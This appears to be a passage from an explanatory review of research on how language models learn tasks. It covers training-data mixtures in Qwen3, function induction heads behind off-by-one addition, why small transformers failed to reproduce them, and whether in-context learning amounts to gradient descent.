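In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which sources were used explained 77 per cent of the variation in accuracy on unseen mixtures, and how many were used explained 11 per cent. Under the formula, larger mixtures can also do better on average even when some sources are harmful. Suppose two sources each add 4 points and a third subtracts 5. The average source then adds 1 point, so larger mixtures do better on average, but the best mixture leaves out the harmful source.

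Training Qwen3 on all seven other types of training data raised its accuracy on multi-step questions only from 20 to 22 per cent. Leaving out three of those types, including criticisms, raised it to 34 per cent. One type could also help another without the reverse being true. Replacing an average source with definitions improved accuracy on multi-step questions by 5.3 points, while adding multi-step questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points.

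Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions for eight new comparisons before training the models. The average error was 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 for predicting no change, so the formula has some predictive power. But smaller mixtures contain more examples from each source, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this from the effect of which sources were chosen.

These results are compatible with the threshold found in synthetic tasks. Every rewriting rule gives the model practice at the same find-and-replace procedure, so learning one rule is unlikely to interfere with learning another. Natural tasks, however, may require different kinds of answer from similar text. The study also compared at most seven types of question, each with many different examples, so it provides little evidence about how many instructions a model needs before it can generalise.

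### Off-by-one addition

The third check starts from a behaviour already found in large models. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave pretrained models sums such as "1 + 1 = 3" and "2 + 2 = 5", followed by "3 + 3 =". The answer that fits the pattern is 7. All six models could follow the pattern to some extent and improved as they saw more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight.

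To find the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows an effect along chosen connections. They propose three steps:

1. At the "=" in "1 + 1 = 3", the model has already prepared the ordinary answer, 2. When it reads 3 instead, heads that attend to the previous token record the difference.
2. At the final "=", a group of "function induction" heads attends to the earlier answers and adds the instruction to increase the result by one.
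3. Heads in the last two layers weigh the ordinary answer, 6, against the shifted one, 7.

Ordinary induction heads copy a token, but the heads in step 2 transfer an operation, so they can help produce an answer that appears in none of the examples.

With 16 examples, Gemma got 86 per cent of single-digit sums right. Ye and colleagues then replaced the output of six function induction heads with their output on ordinary addition. Accuracy fell to zero because the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Each function induction head contributed only part of the operation. For example, one favoured the next number up, while another suppressed the original number. When the researchers added the outputs of nine such heads to the prompt "2 = 2, 3 =", together they favoured 4.

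The same heads also mattered when the model had to shift the letters of multiple-choice answers or encode letters by moving them along the alphabet. The account is incomplete, because the first circuit identified recovered 78 per cent of the difference between ordinary and shifted addition, and the role of the heads in the last two layers is uncertain.

### Why small models did not reproduce it

Ye and colleagues then trained three-layer transformers from scratch on sums up to 99, with five examples in each prompt. The table gives percentage accuracy.

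| Training data | Ordinary addition | Off by one | Off by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 98.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Half ordinary, half off by one | 53.7 | 42.3 | 1.7 |
| Half ordinary, half off by two | 16.0 | 75.7 | 10.6 |

The models in the second row had learned to add but seem to have ignored the examples. Their two main scores total 96 per cent, as expected if they chose between the ordinary and shifted answers regardless of the prompt.

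In the last row, models that had never trained on off-by-one addition got 75.7 per cent of it right. They had apparently settled on a compromise between the two answers they had seen, so after training on both 2 and 4 as the answer to 1 + 1, they tended to answer 3. Their low scores on the two tasks they had practised show that they had not generalised to a new task, but a researcher who tested only off-by-one addition would have concluded that they had.

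Adding layers or changing the mixture did not help, and Ye and colleagues do not know what was missing. One possibility is the order of training. In Gemma, the mechanism depends on the model strongly predicting the ordinary answer, which the example then contradicts. A model trained on both tasks from the start makes no such strong prediction. Ye and colleagues suggest training on ordinary addition first, which would test this idea.

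The models may also have seen too few tasks. Zhang and colleagues' models needed hundreds of rewriting rules before they learned to use a new one, while these models saw at most two kinds of addition. Training may also have ended too soon. Ye and colleagues stopped when validation accuracy had not improved for 50 epochs, and models of this kind can plateau for a long time before they learn where to attend. The failure therefore shows that these training conditions were insufficient, but it does not show that a small transformer cannot learn the mechanism.

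### Does in-context learning use gradient descent?

A longer dispute concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from demonstrations without changing its weights. Training usually changes the weights by gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. Some researchers have proposed that a transformer does something similar as it reads the demonstrations.

For a simple linear task, one attention layer can carry out such a step exactly. Suppose the task is y = Wx, and a learner starts with W = 0. One step of gradient descent on N examples, with learning rate η, gives the prediction

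ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

for a new input x. Attention without its usual rescaling can compute this sum by weighting each output yᵢ by how well its input matches the new one. For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct.

*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises experiments in which small transformers trained on problems of this kind produce outputs that closely match those of gradient descent or related methods, much as the theory suggests. It also summarises a proof that a simplified transformer with the best weights carries out one step of such a method.

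In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that constructions for in-context gradient descent show only that suitable weights exist. The small models were trained only on sequences of examples from the family of tasks used to test them, whereas a pretrained model learns from ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, one construction would require some weight matrices to be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, but LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are far less sparse.

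The argument from sparsity counts only against that construction, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden states would fill the matrices with non-zero numbers without changing what the network computes. Shen and colleagues' argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's predictions changed when they rearranged eight demonstrations. LLaMA therefore can't exactly match that form of gradient descent, though a version that updates after each example could also depend on order.

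Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined evidence that demonstrations change a pretrained model's internal vectors in the same direction as fine-tuning does. They found that one of the original measures could give random changes a similarity of 0.25. With a corrected measure, trained models averaged 0.09 across five datasets, and so did models with random weights, which cannot learn from demonstrations. A second measure, based on attention, was higher for the trained models (0.22) than for the random ones (0.15).

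They also point out that when a model reads demonstrations, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on the layers after it. Removing this dependence from gradient descent raised its average similarity to in-context learning on the corrected measure from 0.10 to 0.17 across six datasets, which is still low.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "gradient descent". In the linear experiments, the transformer improves a tiny model, such as W, that exists only in its hidden states. Deutch and colleagues tested whether in-context learning resembles fine-tuning the transformer's own weights. Their results are strong evidence against that broader claim but do not contradict the small-model result. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the comparison to reinforcement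 learning, for prompts that contain earlier outputs and their scores. They also note that the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

### The differences that recur

Pretraining affects all three checks. It gives a model abilities and expectations that the researcher did not choose, such as the ordinary addition that off-by-one addition builds on. It also makes a proper control difficult, because it is hard to produce a version of Llama that has never seen a refusal. The TinyStories experiment is a useful compromise because its models write connected text and the researchers still decided what the models learned first.

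Natural requests can also be ambiguous about what matters most, which a synthetic instruction with one correct output cannot be. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A model will struggle to obey the constraint and still write a good recipe. Their training made models more likely to prioritise the constraint, and Tülu's score on a general test of helpful answers fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

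Longer answers are harder to score. A program can check one token exactly, but the TinyStories study needed another language model to decide whether a story contained a twist. Siboni and Rostami counted an open answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference written by GPT-5-mini. When they considered only single-sentence answers, their two largest effects remained, but two others disappeared or reversed. The length and form of an answer can therefore affect a result even when the model's ability is the same.

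The number of parameters may matter less than the training data. Siboni and Rostami's estimates of which tasks help which others were similar across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and correlated at 0.76 to 0.92 with those for the largest model. The estimates changed much more with a different collection of papers, although that collection was also smaller. In off-by-one addition, Llama 2 7B got only 6 per cent of single-digit sums right, far below newer models of about the same size. A three-layer transformer trained on a few kinds of sum differs from these models in size and data. Training equally small models on ordinary text before the sums would help to separate the effects of size and data.
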